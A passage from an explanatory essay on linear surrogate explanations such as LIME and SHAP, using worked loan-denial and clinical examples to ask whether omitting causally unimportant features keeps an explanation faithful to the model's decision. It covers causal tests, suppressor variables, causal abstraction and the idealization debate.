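# Linear surrogate explanations of AI decisions: does dropping causally unimportant features keep them faithful?

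## What is a linear surrogate explanation, and what does it leave out?

A linear surrogate explanation is a short account of why a complex model gave a particular output. Software fits a simpler model, a weighted sum of input features, to the complex model's behaviour on similar cases, then lists the features with the largest weights.

The demand for such explanations comes from how people now build predictive models. A bank that scores loan applications with a written checklist can read the reason for a denial off the checklist. But the output of a deep neural network, or a forest of a thousand decision trees, depends on so many small calculations that nobody can follow them from start to finish, and some owners also keep the workings secret. People usually call such a model a black box. Its inputs, or the human-readable parts of them, are features, such as an applicant's debt, a word in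 an email, or a region of a photograph. Its output is typically a score, which a threshold turns into a decision. An applicant who is denied a loan usually wants to know which facts in her application led to the denial, rather than how the whole model works.

Methods that answer this kind of question are widely used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes feature attribution, which divides credit for an output among the features, as one of the main interfaces between complex models and their users. It lists debugging, user trust, regulatory compliance and scientific discovery among the purposes of attribution. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a primer for clinical researchers, presents two such methods, LIME and SHAP, as the tools for finding out why a particular patient received a particular risk prediction.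 The primer teaches them on a public dataset, so it is better evidence of what clinical researchers are learning than of what happens in patient care.

Linear surrogate explanations all leave things out on purpose. Some philosophers defend these omissions as idealizations, deliberate falsehoods that help people understand a complicated system. Critics reply that an explanation's short list of features can name the wrong causes and leave readers confident in them. To judge who is right, we need to know fairly exactly how features get left out.

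### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any model, so it only needs to send the model inputs and read the outputs. "Local" means that the weighted sum only has to hold near one case.

LIME first represents the case as a row of switches, one for each readable feature, all turned on. Each switch stands for a word in a text, or for a patch of similar neighbouring pixels in an image. The switches are for the human reader, and the black box may compute with something quite different, such as long strings of numbers that encode words. Tables of figures need an extra step, which *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes in detail. The software divides each numerical feature into ranges and keeps a switch for the range that contains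 the applicant's value. "Off" then means "in some other range", so the weight on that switch measures the effect of being inside the range rather than outside it. The weight is not a slope, so it can't be read as the effect of each extra dollar of debt.

The software then makes thousands of altered copies of the case by turning random switches off. A copy of an email lacks some of its words, a copy of a photograph has some patches greyed out, and a copy of a loan application might have a debt figure from a different range. Whatever replaces a switched-off feature is its reference value. The black box scores every copy, and the software gives more weight to copies with more switches still on, because they are closer to the original.

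What remains is a regression. LIME looks for the simple model that best reproduces the black box's scores on the nearby copies while staying short enough to read:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the case and f is the black box. G is the family of simple models on offer, g is one of them, and ξ(x) is the winner, which serves as the explanation. Each altered copy appears in two forms: z is the copy as the black box receives it, and z′ is the same copy as a row of ones and zeros. L adds up the squared gaps between the two models' outputs over all the copies. The factor πₓ(z) is the closeness weight; it shrinks as the distance D between copy and case grows, and σ sets how fast. In the linear version g is a weighted sum,

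g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + … ,

with one weight for each switch and a constant w₀ for the score when every switch is off. (Ribeiro and colleagues print the formula without the constant.)

The last symbol, Ω, is the penalty for complexity, which starts to remove features. In LIME, Ω is zero if g has at most K nonzero weights and infinite otherwise. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so the software uses a lasso to approximate that choice. A lasso is a regression that penalizes the total size of the weights. As the lasso penalty increases, weak weights drop to exactly zero. Once K features are left, an ordinary least-squares fit sets their final weights.

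The mathematics does not determine K, the number of features listed. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to ten in their simulated tests and six in a test with human readers, and they note that it could be as large as the user can handle. The length of the list therefore reflects how much the reader can handle, and when K is ten, the feature ranked eleventh is left out however large its weight.

The reader sees the result as a bar chart, with bars in one direction for features that raised the score and in the other for features that lowered it. Ribeiro and colleagues' main example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on posts reserved for testing. The chart for one post gave prominent bars to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are words from the message header. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent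 of those belonged to the atheism class. Six or ten bars were enough to show that the classifier had learned a quirk of the archive.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that the same method can produce SHAP explanations. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and a feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which features can be added. A weighted linear fit over every setting of the switches returns exactly these values if the penalty Ω is zero and a special set of weights replaces closeness. These weights treat a copy with only one switch off the same as a copy with only one switch on. The intact case and the case with everything off have infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match the black box on both. SHAP's bars therefore add up exactly to the difference between the black box's scores for those two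 cases. LIME's bars need not add up to any particular total, which Padmanabhan and colleagues criticize because a reader cannot check whether the chart is complete. The SHAP fit also has no limit K on the number of features, so if a SHAP chart shows only a few, someone shortened the list after the fit.

### A loan denial that the method gets right

Suppose a lender's black-box model computes a denial score that starts at 0.10 and adds 0.50 for high debt, 0.25 for a past default, and 0.05 for a new account. The lender denies every application with a score above 0.5. One applicant has all three features, so her score is 0.90.

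Three switches allow only eight copies, so the software can try them all, and for simplicity this example counts each equally. Because the black box is a weighted sum, the fit recovers it exactly, with a constant of 0.10 and weights of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.05. With K set to two, the software drops the new account, which has the smallest weight, and refits the other two features. Their weights stay the same, but the constant rises to 0.125 because half of the copies have a new account and the constant absorbs its average effect. For this applicant, the shortened surrogate gives 0.125 + 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.875.

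| High debt | Past default | New account | Black-box score | Two-feature surrogate | Decision under both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.90 | 0.875 | deny |
| yes | yes | no | 0.85 | 0.875 | deny |
| yes | no | yes | 0.65 | 0.625 | deny |
| yes | no | no | 0.60 | 0.625 | deny |
| no | yes | yes | 0.40 | 0.375 | approve |
| no | yes | no | 0.35 | 0.375 | approve |
| no | no | yes | 0.15 | 0.125 | approve |
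| no | no | no | 0.10 | 0.125 | approve |

The surrogate misses every score by 0.025 but matches every decision. Whether it can safely omit the account depends on how the black box uses the account. If the applicant's account were old instead of new, and her debt and default stayed the same, the true score would fall from 0.90 to 0.85, and the black box would still deny her. (The 0.875 is the surrogate's estimate, which averages out the account.) Changing only the account doesn't change the decision in any row. An explanation that tells this applicant her debt and default counted against her, but doesn't mention the account, therefore hides nothing that could have got her the loan.

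In the table, adding or removing a past default never changes a decision either, even though its bar is half as long as the bar for debt. A long bar means that a feature has a large effect on the score, but that effect may not change the decision, which is what the applicant cares about.

### Three kinds of omission

The surrogate works well in the loan example because the black box is additive and has few features, one of which is clearly minor. Real models differ in all three respects, and what a surrogate loses depends on how they differ.

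The omission people usually have in mind is dropping features with small weights. This is harmless in the table above. It is less obviously harmless if the black box has ten more features worth 0.05 each, because any one of them could go unnoticed, yet together they weigh as much as high debt. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that hundreds or thousands of features may contribute significantly to one prediction, and they conclude that nobody could take in an explanation that included them all. That is a good reason to keep the list short, but it doesn't show that the omitted features are negligible together.

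A shortened list of features can seem to contradict the prediction it explains, as in a heart-disease example from Padmanabhan and colleagues' primer. They trained a random forest on 11 clinical features and used LIME to chart the five most influential for one person, Patient 22, whose predicted risk was low. A flat ST slope (a feature of the exercise electrocardiogram) raised the risk by 0.19, the absence of angina during exercise lowered it by 0.13, and the type of chest pain lowered it by 0.02. Two more features had small effects in opposite directions. The three stated values sum to +0.04, although the predicted risk was low. Most of what made the risk low must lie in the constant, in features off the chart, or in the surrogate's own error, and the chart doesn't show which. For the same patient and forest, SHAP made chest pain type the largest downward influence, at −0.15. Padmanabhan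 and colleagues caution that LIME's selection may exclude clinically relevant factors.

A weighted sum also cannot represent interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, even if it keeps every feature. Sarpong and Commey use the smallest possible example, a model that multiplies two on-off features. Suppose the score is 1 if a loan applicant has both high debt and a past default, and 0 otherwise. Measured against an applicant with neither, the Shapley values are one half for each feature. An equally weighted linear fit to the four possible combinations of the features also gives one half each, with a constant of −0.25. A reader of the chart would naturally infer that clearing the debt halves the score, but the score actually falls to 0. The surrogate gives an applicant with both features 0.75 instead of 1, and gives an applicant with neither −0.25, which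 cannot be a probability. Sarpong and Commey add that the split depends on the comparison. Measured against an applicant who has high debt but no default, the default accounts for the whole score. Both splits are correct for their comparisons, but bar charts rarely show which comparison was used.

A linear surrogate can also miss the effects of large changes, because it imitates the black box only near one case. Ribeiro and colleagues note that features that matter locally may not matter globally, and vice versa. For example, a model might add 0.50 to the score of anyone who owes more than $20,000, and an applicant might owe $40,000. If the altered copies have debts between $35,000 and $45,000, the black box gives them all the same score, other things being equal. The fit then gives debt a weight of zero and drops the feature that led to the rejection. LIME's standard treatment of tables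 gives some protection, depending on the settings, because it compares the applicant's debt range with other ranges instead of changing the figure slightly. The closeness weights also give little influence to copies with many features changed at once. Those copies are the relevant ones for an applicant who plans to pay off her debt, keep her account for another two years and find a better-paid job.

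### Matching the output and naming the cause

The obvious way to check whether an omission has done damage is to compare the surrogate's outputs with the black box's. A close match is called fidelity, and L in LIME's objective measures the lack of it. People easily confuse fidelity with faithfulness, which is whether the explanation names the features that actually drove the output.

Suppose that the lender's files also record whether a debt collector has ever written to the applicant, and that in the cases used to fit the surrogate, applicants have such a letter exactly when they have a past default. The black box does not use the letter. A surrogate that gives the letter a weight of 0.25 and the default a weight of zero still reproduces every score, so it has perfect fidelity even though it relies on a feature that the black box never used. LIME guards against this particular error by switching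 features off separately, so that some copies have a default without a letter. However, the black box must then score combinations of features that may not occur among real applicants, and its behaviour on them may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real ones. A surrogate can also include the right features and still have imperfect fidelity. In the multiplication example, the surrogate gives weight to both of the features that mattered and no others, yet it misses the score by 0.25 on every copy.

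*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) makes the same distinction for a different kind of surrogate, an open language model that researchers study in place of a closed one. It measures separately whether two models give similar predictions and whether those predictions change in similar ways when inputs are removed one at a time. It treats similar predictions without similar changes as a critical failure.

Ribeiro and colleagues use "faithful" to mean that an explanation's outputs match the model's, but their experiment on whether LIME is faithful tests whether it finds the features the model uses. They trained two kinds of simple classifier on reviews of books and DVDs, built so that no prediction used more than ten features, and found that LIME recovered over 90 percent of those features. This is good evidence that LIME can find the right features in simple models, but weak evidence about dropping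 features, because the explanations also had room for ten and did not have to leave out any that mattered.

*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) also uses the term "faithfulness", but it measures whether cases that fit an explanation get the same output from the model, which is closer to fidelity. On three sets of loan and credit data, LIME explanations used as predictors had false positive rates of 19.78, 15.71 and 3.33 percent, while every other method compared had a rate of zero. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) reverses the terms and defines fidelity as agreement with the mechanisms behind the prediction. Agreeing on a definition would still not settle how to measure faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that existing measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

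Even a linear surrogate with high fidelity in the strict sense can miss the part of a neural network's output that makes the network worth using. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates closely matched neural networks on regression tasks but predicted the real outcomes less accurately than the networks did, and in some cases less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

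A surrogate can therefore score well on the usual check without resolving the applicant's two worries: whether the features missing from her chart were really unimportant to the decision, and whether the chart will leave her with a true belief about why she was turned down.

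## What makes a feature causally unimportant to a model's decision?

Calling a feature causally unimportant is a claim about what would have happened if the feature had been different. The philosopher James Woodward bases his account of causation on this idea. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first in the right way would change the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes causes, on this view, as handles for manipulating their effects.

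The change must be made "in the right way" because two things can change together without one causing the other. Falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings a storm, but pushing the needle down does not start a storm. A patient may recover after taking a useless drug because she expects to recover. Woodward therefore uses "intervention" only for changes that meet four conditions. The change must completely override whatever normally sets the cause. It must not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the cause, as taking the drug does through the patient's expectations. It must not itself result from something that affects the outcome by another route, and it must leave the outcome's other causes as they were.

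In medicine or economics, meeting these conditions usually takes a controlled experiment. With a black-box model, someone can test whether an input mattered by typing a different number into one field and running the model again. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers can measure and set every part of a neural network exactly, which they can't do with weather, brains or economies. Changing only one thing is harder when the feature is a human-readable part of an input. Deleting a word from an email also shifts the position of every later word, and greying out a patch of a photograph creates an edge that wasn't there before.

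An effect also depends on the circumstances. The encyclopedia defines the causal effect of changing X from x′ to x, in background circumstances B, as

effect = Y(X set to x, in B) − Y(X set to x′, in B)

where Y is the outcome. If the model is a weighted sum, B cancels out. If features interact, it doesn't, and the same feature can be idle in one applicant's file and decisive in another's.

Definitions of "no effect" differ mainly in the circumstances they consider. Geiger and colleagues say an output depends on a variable if changing that variable would change the output for at least one setting of the other variables. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) defines a narrower question about one observed input and output, with everything else held fixed. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally null at the population level if the outcome has the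 same distribution whatever value an intervention gives that feature.

A population-level definition can miss effects on individuals. Suppose a fraud filter flags an application when the applicant either says she is self-employed or encloses business accounts, but not both, and that half of all applicants enclose accounts, whatever they say about their work. The filter would flag half of the applicants if everyone claimed to be self-employed, and also half if nobody did. The claim is therefore causally null under this definition, although changing it would reverse the result for every applicant. An applicant who asks why the lender turned her down needs to know what affected her own result, which can't be learned from the population average.

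### Three tests for a single decision

The simplest test for one case is to change one feature, leave the rest alone, and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the feature is a difference-maker. Lawyers call this the but-for test because they use it to decide whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. The earlier applicant has high debt, a past default and a new account, and her lender denies anyone who scores above 0.5. Removing her debt lowers her score from 0.90 to 0.40 and gets her the loan. Removing either of the other features leaves her above the threshold, so only her debt is a difference-maker.

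A second test removes several features together. Without both the default and the new account, her score is 0.60, which is still a denial, so the lender's decision doesn't depend on the two together either. But suppose another lender starts from 0.10 and adds 0.05 for each of ten minor marks on a file. An applicant with all ten scores 0.60. Removing any one mark lowers her score to 0.55, which is still a denial, but removing any two lowers it to 0.50 and gets her the loan. Ten separate but-for tests would find every mark unimportant, and an explanation that relied on them would have no features left. Testing groups of features avoids this problem, but a model with thirty features has more than a billion subsets to test.

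The third test looks instead for features that are enough to secure the decision. Computer scientists define a sufficient reason, or abductive explanation, as a set of features that guarantees the output when held at their actual values, whatever values the other features take. The set must also be minimal, meaning that removing any feature would break the guarantee. High debt is a sufficient reason for the first lender's denial, because with high debt the score can't fall below 0.60. The default and the new account together are not, because without high debt they bring the score to only 0.40. A feature that belongs to no sufficient reason is irrelevant to the decision, so by this test too, only the debt matters.

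### Same bars, opposite causes

The tests agree about the first lender because its model is a weighted sum with one dominant feature. They disagree about three rules. Each rule has two yes/no features, and the applicant has both.

OR outputs 1 (deny) if at least one feature is present. AND, the rule in the earlier multiplication example, outputs 1 only if both are present. XOR, the rule in the fraud filter, outputs 1 if exactly one is present. We fit a weighted sum to the four possible copies of the case, counting each copy equally. A feature's weight is the average output when it is present minus the average output when it is absent. For OR, the output averages 1 when the first feature is present and 0.5 when it is absent, so its weight is 0.5. The second feature has the same weight by symmetry. The four outputs average 0.75, and each feature is present in half the copies, so the constant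 is 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25. The same arithmetic gives the other rows.

| Rule | Output with both | Remove either one | Remove both | Sufficient reasons | Weights | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | stays 1 | becomes 0 | each feature alone | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 |
| AND | 1 | becomes 0 | becomes 0 | the two together | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.25 |
| XOR | 0 | becomes 1 | stays 0 | the two together | 0 and 0 | 0.5 |

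OR and AND produce identical bars. An applicant facing the AND rule can get her loan by fixing either problem, but under the OR rule she has to fix both, and the chart doesn't show which rule applies. Checking fidelity doesn't help either, because the surrogate is off by 0.25 on every output under both rules. The two surrogates differ only in their constant, which a chart of the bars alone leaves out. With a cut-off of 0.5, each surrogate reproduces all four decisions of its own rule, so a reader who had the whole equation could work out what to do.

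XOR is a worse case because both weights are zero. A method that drops small weights would drop both features, even though changing either one reverses the output. The group test also fails here, because removing both features together changes nothing, so the pair looks unimportant. Of the three tests, only the search for sufficient reasons keeps both features under all three rules.

LIME's closeness weighting changes these results. In the extreme case, where only the original and the copies with one feature switched off count, each feature's weight equals the effect of switching it off. The weights become 0 and 0 under OR, 1 and 1 under AND, and −1 and −1 under XOR. A very narrow neighbourhood therefore turns LIME into the but-for test. This distinguishes AND from OR and reveals the features that were hidden under XOR, but an applicant rejected under the OR rule would see a chart showing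 that nothing counted against her.

OR is an old problem for theories of causation, because each feature is a backup for the other. The encyclopedia describes how geneticists deal with a backup gene that takes over when the main gene fails. They keep one gene inactive and vary the other. The same procedure works on a model. If we set the past default to "no" and vary the debt, the output changes with it. Debt is therefore a cause of the output under a combination of interventions, even though removing it alone doesn't change the output.

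An explanation can pass a reasonable test and still mislead under OR, where either high debt or a past default is enough for denial. Suppose the lender denies an applicant who has both, but tells her only about the debt. This omission satisfies the philosopher Emily Sullivan's elimination rule, which requires that removing any discarded feature leave the decision unchanged, because the lender would have denied her even without the default. The explanation also names a sufficient reason for the denial. But if she pays off the debt and applies again, the lender will deny her because of the default. She needed to know the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision, which under OR means changing both features.

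A feature that belongs to no sufficient reason for a decision can still matter to what an applicant does next. For example, a lender might deny anyone who has high debt or no credit history. An applicant with high debt and a long history will be denied as long as her debt stays high, so her history is irrelevant to the denial by all three tests. But if she pays off the debt and closes her old accounts, and loses her credit history as a result, the lender will deny her again. The tests don't cover this second denial because they apply only to the applicant as she is now.

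### What it means to remove a feature

Software that "removes" a feature replaces its value, and the choice of replacement can determine the result. In the earlier lending example, the black box adds 0.25 for a past default and does not use the debt collector's letter that always accompanies one. Suppose one applicant in five has both a default and a letter, and the software removes the default from one such applicant's file.

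- If the software uses a fixed reference value of "no default", her score falls by 0.25. If the reference value happened to be "default", her score wouldn't move.
- If it copies the value from randomly chosen applicants, four in five of them have no default, so her score falls by 0.20 on average.
- If it copies only from applicants who resemble her in the fields that remain, they all have a letter, so they all have a default, and her score doesn't fall at all.

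The third option, a conditional draw, can also give importance to the letter, which the black box never uses. This happens because anyone who knows that an applicant has a letter can infer the default, and with it the extra 0.25. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) recommends draws from the whole population when the aim is to explain the model, because they give importance only to features that the model uses. The choice between the two kinds of draw also changes Shapley values.

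The paper supports its preference with a test on loan applications. It ranked features by Shapley values computed each way, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values. Replacing features in the order based on population draws lowered the predicted log odds of default much more than using the other order. This is some evidence that the ranking identifies the features that affect the model's output, but the test is close to circular for a linear model, because replacing a feature with its average changes the output by exactly the amount the method had assigned to that feature.

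*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) gives a causal argument for the same choice. Overwriting one field while leaving the others alone is an intervention on that input. Averaging over such interventions gives the same result as averaging over the population, with no adjustment for the other fields. Conditional draws instead estimate the output an observer should expect if she can see only some of the fields.

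Random draws also make the test's result a probability instead of a yes or no. Under the OR rule, suppose half of all applicants have high debt and one in five has a past default, independently of each other. If the software redraws both features for an applicant who has both, the denial survives 60 percent of the time. A report that "removing" these features usually changes nothing would be accurate, even though they are the whole reason for the denial.

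### Causes in the model and causes in the world

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* distinguishes a person's true features from the values entered into the algorithm. Overwriting a field in the input to a loan-default model can change the model's prediction, but it doesn't change the person's true features or the circumstances that determine whether they actually default.

Suppressor variables show how far the two can diverge. A suppressor carries no information about the outcome, but it helps a model to clean up another feature that does. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, imagine a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model corrects each reading for the patient's age. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives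 the smallest version:

x₁ = s + d,  x₂ = d,  model output = x₁ − x₂ = s

Here s is the signal and d is a disturbance. The weights are 1 and −1, so the two inputs look equally important, although x₂ contains only the disturbance.

The uninformative feature can even have the larger weight. In one example from Haufe and colleagues, only the first of two features is related to the outcome, but the noise in the two is correlated. The best linear model then gives the second feature −c·s₁/s₂ times the weight of the first, where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. With the noise variances in their illustration, 0.8 and 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 would make the uninformative feature's weight slightly larger in absolute value.

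In the blood-pressure example, whether age is a cause of the model's output depends on whether the change is made to the age field or to the patient. Suppose a patient's reading is 150 and the normal reading for her age is 120, so the model's output is 30. If someone edits the age field so that the normal reading becomes 140, but leaves the 150 alone, the output drops to 10, so age makes a difference to the model's output. If the patient herself grew older until her normal reading was 140, her actual reading would rise to 170 and the output would still be 30. Haufe and colleagues write of an equivalent example that interventions on the suppressor would not affect the model's output. This is true of changes to the patient but false of changes to one input field, which are the changes that LIME makes.

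Their main criticism is that LIME, SHAP and several other methods give importance to suppressors. These methods are right to do so if the question is what the model responds to. The criticism holds if readers also want the chart to show why the model uses a feature. A hiring model may give weight to an applicant's sex because sex helps it predict job performance, or because it is subtracting the influence of sex from another feature so that its output won't depend on sex. Those are very different findings for a regulator, but the bar for sex could look the same in both cases. Tests that delete features don't resolve this. Deleting a suppressor makes the model's predictions worse, so a method that highlights the suppressor appears faithful.

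Researchers often read explanations of a model as findings about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42 percent drew conclusions about the data rather than the model, and that another 15 percent used language that readers could take that way. Of the first group, 76 percent appeared in journals they classed as top.

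To show what can go wrong, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applications with a known linear rule and trained a neural network that classified 86 percent of test cases correctly. For one applicant, a married man they call John, SHAP ranked late payments as the most important feature, although credit score had the largest coefficient in the true rule. It also gave marriage a negative value when its true effect was positive. The ranking is not necessarily an error, because a SHAP value measures the effect of John's value compared with the average, while a coefficient measures the effect of a given change. John had no late payments and the simulated average was 12, so his clean record may well have helped him more than his credit score did. The data do not explain the wrong sign for marriage as easily, but the network might have learned a small penalty for marriage, in which case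 SHAP would have described the network correctly.

### LIME as a simplified causal model

If we can intervene on a model's inputs, then a surrogate that matches the model's outputs on many altered inputs has captured something causal. Geiger and colleagues develop this idea in their theory of causal abstraction. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a complex one if interventions on the simple model correspond to interventions on the complex one and have matching results. The theory also allows approximate matches and includes a measure of how far apart the results are.

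To fit LIME into this scheme, they reduce both the black box and the surrogate to two variables, an input that causes an output. Feeding in a particular input counts as an intervention. Their measure of LIME's fidelity is then

(1/n) Σ distance(black box's output on y, surrogate's output on y)

where the sum runs over the n inputs y in a neighbourhood of the case. It is an average error, so a lower number means a closer match. Unlike the original method, it counts every neighbour equally and assumes that both models take the same inputs. With absolute error as the distance, the measure is 0.25 for OR, 0.25 for AND and 0.5 for XOR.

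This description leaves out everything between input and output. Geiger and colleagues conclude that LIME, without further grounding, provides no meaningful information about the causal structure in between. Consider two programs that both apply the OR rule. One checks for a past default, denies the application if it finds one, and otherwise checks the debt. The other checks the debt first. If an applicant has both problems, the first program never reads her debt and the second never reads her default. The two programs give the same output for every input, so LIME, like any method that only compares inputs with outputs, gives them the same explanation.

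How much the loss matters depends on what someone wants to know. The applicant wants to know which changes to her file would have got her the loan, and those changes are the same for both programs. An auditor who wants to know whether the software ever read a forbidden field would have to inspect its code, because a surrogate could match the software's output on every possible input without showing whether the software read that field.

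### Do causal links among the inputs matter?

In *Position*, Karimi (2026) makes the broadest causal criticism of explanation methods, arguing that every question about explaining AI is a causal question. He sorts these questions into six kinds, covering the data, the model's workings and individual decisions. His first theorem is that the true causal model of the system is enough to answer all six kinds. His second is that any other causal model must get at least one kind wrong.

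The second theorem is weaker than it sounds. It assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions, and the conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. Because the theorem concerns all six questions together, it doesn't show that someone who asks only one, such as which inputs moved this score, needs the whole causal model to get a correct answer. Karimi presents the theorems as an ideal and concedes that explanations based on correlation may be enough for spotting patterns, biases or anomalies.

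More specifically, he objects that LIME alters inputs independently of each other and so ignores the causal relations among them in the real world. He blames this for the unrealistic copies already mentioned, which can make the weights reflect arbitrary behaviour by the black box.

The first half of this complaint has little force if the aim is to explain only the model. Defaults cause letters from debt collectors in the world, but the lender's software treats the two as separate fields, and changing one has no effect on the other. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* argues that the only causal fact needed for this purpose is that the inputs cause the output. Karimi's own classification also separates the causal model of the world from that of the AI system.

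A surrogate's weights can mislead when it is fitted to feature combinations that never occur. Suppose a black box adds 0.25 for a default with or without a letter, 0.60 for a letter without a default, and nothing for neither. No applicant has ever had a letter without a default, so nothing in training corrected the 0.60. An equally weighted fit to the four combinations gives the letter a weight of 0.30 and the default a weight of −0.05. A reader would conclude that the letter counted most against the applicant and that the default slightly helped. The weights summarize the model's responses accurately enough, but half of the combinations describe people who don't exist.

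Fixing this requires knowing which combinations of features occur. Ordinary statistics are often enough to find that out, without a causal model of the applicants' lives. But when two features always occur together, copies restricted to realistic combinations can't show which of them the model uses.

Causal links among the inputs matter once the applicant acts on the explanation. Suppose a lender denies anyone with more than $20,000 of debt or less than $5,000 in savings. An applicant owes $25,000 and has $8,000 saved. Changing her debt to $19,000 in the file would get her the loan, so her debt is a but-for cause of the denial. But if she pays off $6,000 of the debt from her savings, she has only $2,000 left, and the lender denies her again.

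## Is leaving out unimportant features a legitimate simplification?

A linear surrogate always gives a false picture of a complex model. It describes the model as a weighted sum of a few features, which is not how a deep neural network or a forest of decision trees works. Critics and defenders agree that the picture is false, but they disagree about whether a person who learns it can still understand the decision.

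### The rationalization objection

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, one of the critics, wrote in 2019 that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", in a passage that the philosopher Andrés Páez reproduces in *Axe the X in XAI*. She argued that a surrogate that matched the black box perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the black box. Anyone who has a use for both must therefore have a surrogate that is sometimes wrong. Rudin concluded that people should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use models simple enough to read directly.

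Her argument is strongest against surrogates for a whole model. A surrogate that only has to hold near one case could match the black box exactly there and be useless everywhere else, so the lender would still need the black box.

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, object to how these explanations are produced rather than to their error. Software generates them after the fact, and the reasons it offers need not be the ones behind the prediction, or have any causal connection with them. They call the benefits "fool's gold" and the result "ersatz understanding", meaning that readers wrongly believe they understand the black box better. Babic and Cohen repeated the criticism in a 2023 paper, which a reviewer in Jotwell, an online law journal, found clear and convincing.

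The philosopher Will Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection, after the stories people tell afterwards to make a decision look reasonable. He reconstructs it as an argument with three premises:

1. The surrogate computes a different function from the black box.
2. The surrogate matches the black box's outputs imperfectly.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably gives no significant degree of understanding.

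If all three are true, surrogates probably give no significant understanding of the models they explain.

Fleisher argues that surrogates give too little understanding to serve their purpose. This is a weaker claim than that of Babic and colleagues, who argue that surrogates create an illusion of understanding. He chose it because critics can defend it more easily. But even if his argument is refuted, a chart could still give an applicant some real understanding of her denial along with a false belief about the rest of it.

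### Fleisher's defence

Fleisher accepts that LIME has both defects, since its designers built it that way. But he argues that they don't prevent understanding, because scientists routinely use models with the same defects. In *Idealization and Explainable AI*, a 2022 conference abstract, he argues that surrogates are idealized models of black boxes. He writes that methods such as LIME "eliminate information about causally unimportant features" and highlight the causal patterns that determine the output.

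A standard example of an idealized model is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

In the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, P is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. The law treats molecules as if they took up no room and never attracted one another, which is false of all real molecules, and at high pressure its predictions are badly wrong. But a student who learns it understands something new about why a balloon swells as it rises. If computing a different function and giving imperfect outputs were enough to stop a surrogate from providing significant understanding, the gas law couldn't provide any either.

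The argument depends on an account of understanding, most of which Fleisher takes from the philosopher Angela Potochnik. On this account, a person understands why something happened if she grasps information about the causal patterns behind it and can use that information. Causal patterns are limited regularities with exceptions, and they describe what tends to happen when someone intervenes. Understanding also comes in degrees, so the student can understand gases to some extent even if a physicist understands them better. Fleisher also draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who holds that a model need only be "true enough" for its purpose.

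The usefulness of one false assumption doesn't justify others, and it is easy to write a simple model that is plainly wrong. Fleisher therefore looks for signs that distinguish idealizations from mistakes. He identifies three benefits that idealizations bring to science and argues that LIME's distortions bring them too.

An economic model that included everything that affects a recession would be as hard to understand as the economy. A linear surrogate is simple enough to work out with pen and paper, and a bar chart is even simpler. Fleisher concedes that mistakes can also make a model simpler, so simplicity by itself does little to show that leaving out features is legitimate.

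A modeller can flag that a variable makes no difference by giving it an obviously false value, often zero. Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science, interprets the gas law this way. He takes its false assumption that molecules never interact as a signal that physicists can ignore interactions under the conditions where the law holds. Fleisher sees the same device in the image version of LIME, which greys out the parts of a photograph that had no important influence on the label.

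Modellers can also simplify by focusing, which means leaving out real causes so that another cause stands out. Vampire bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for bats that went hungry, a behaviour that natural selection would seem to work against. Biologists explain it with a repeated game in which players who return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually and bats that interact only in pairs. Population size and sexual reproduction do affect which traits spread, but the biologists leave them out because they would hide the effect of returning favours. Fleisher thinks LIME focuses in a similar way by considering only small changes to a case.

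He treats each benefit as fallible evidence, and only when the model already fits its data and predicts well. With those qualifications, the reply defeats the general principle behind the objection, because a principle that rules out the gas law along with LIME is too strong. The analogy does much less to show that any particular LIME chart is a good idealization, and the features that LIME drops pose a problem for it.

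### What a missing bar can mean

The features LIME drops make no difference to the decision if it is flagging, but they may make a large difference if it is focusing. A reader who sees only the chart can't tell which LIME is doing, because a dropped feature looks the same either way. Three examples from earlier sections show how much this difference can matter.

| Feature missing from the chart | Why it is missing | Would changing it alone change the decision? |
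|---|---|---|
| A new account, worth 0.05 of a score of 0.90 | It had the smallest weight, and the list had room for two features | No |
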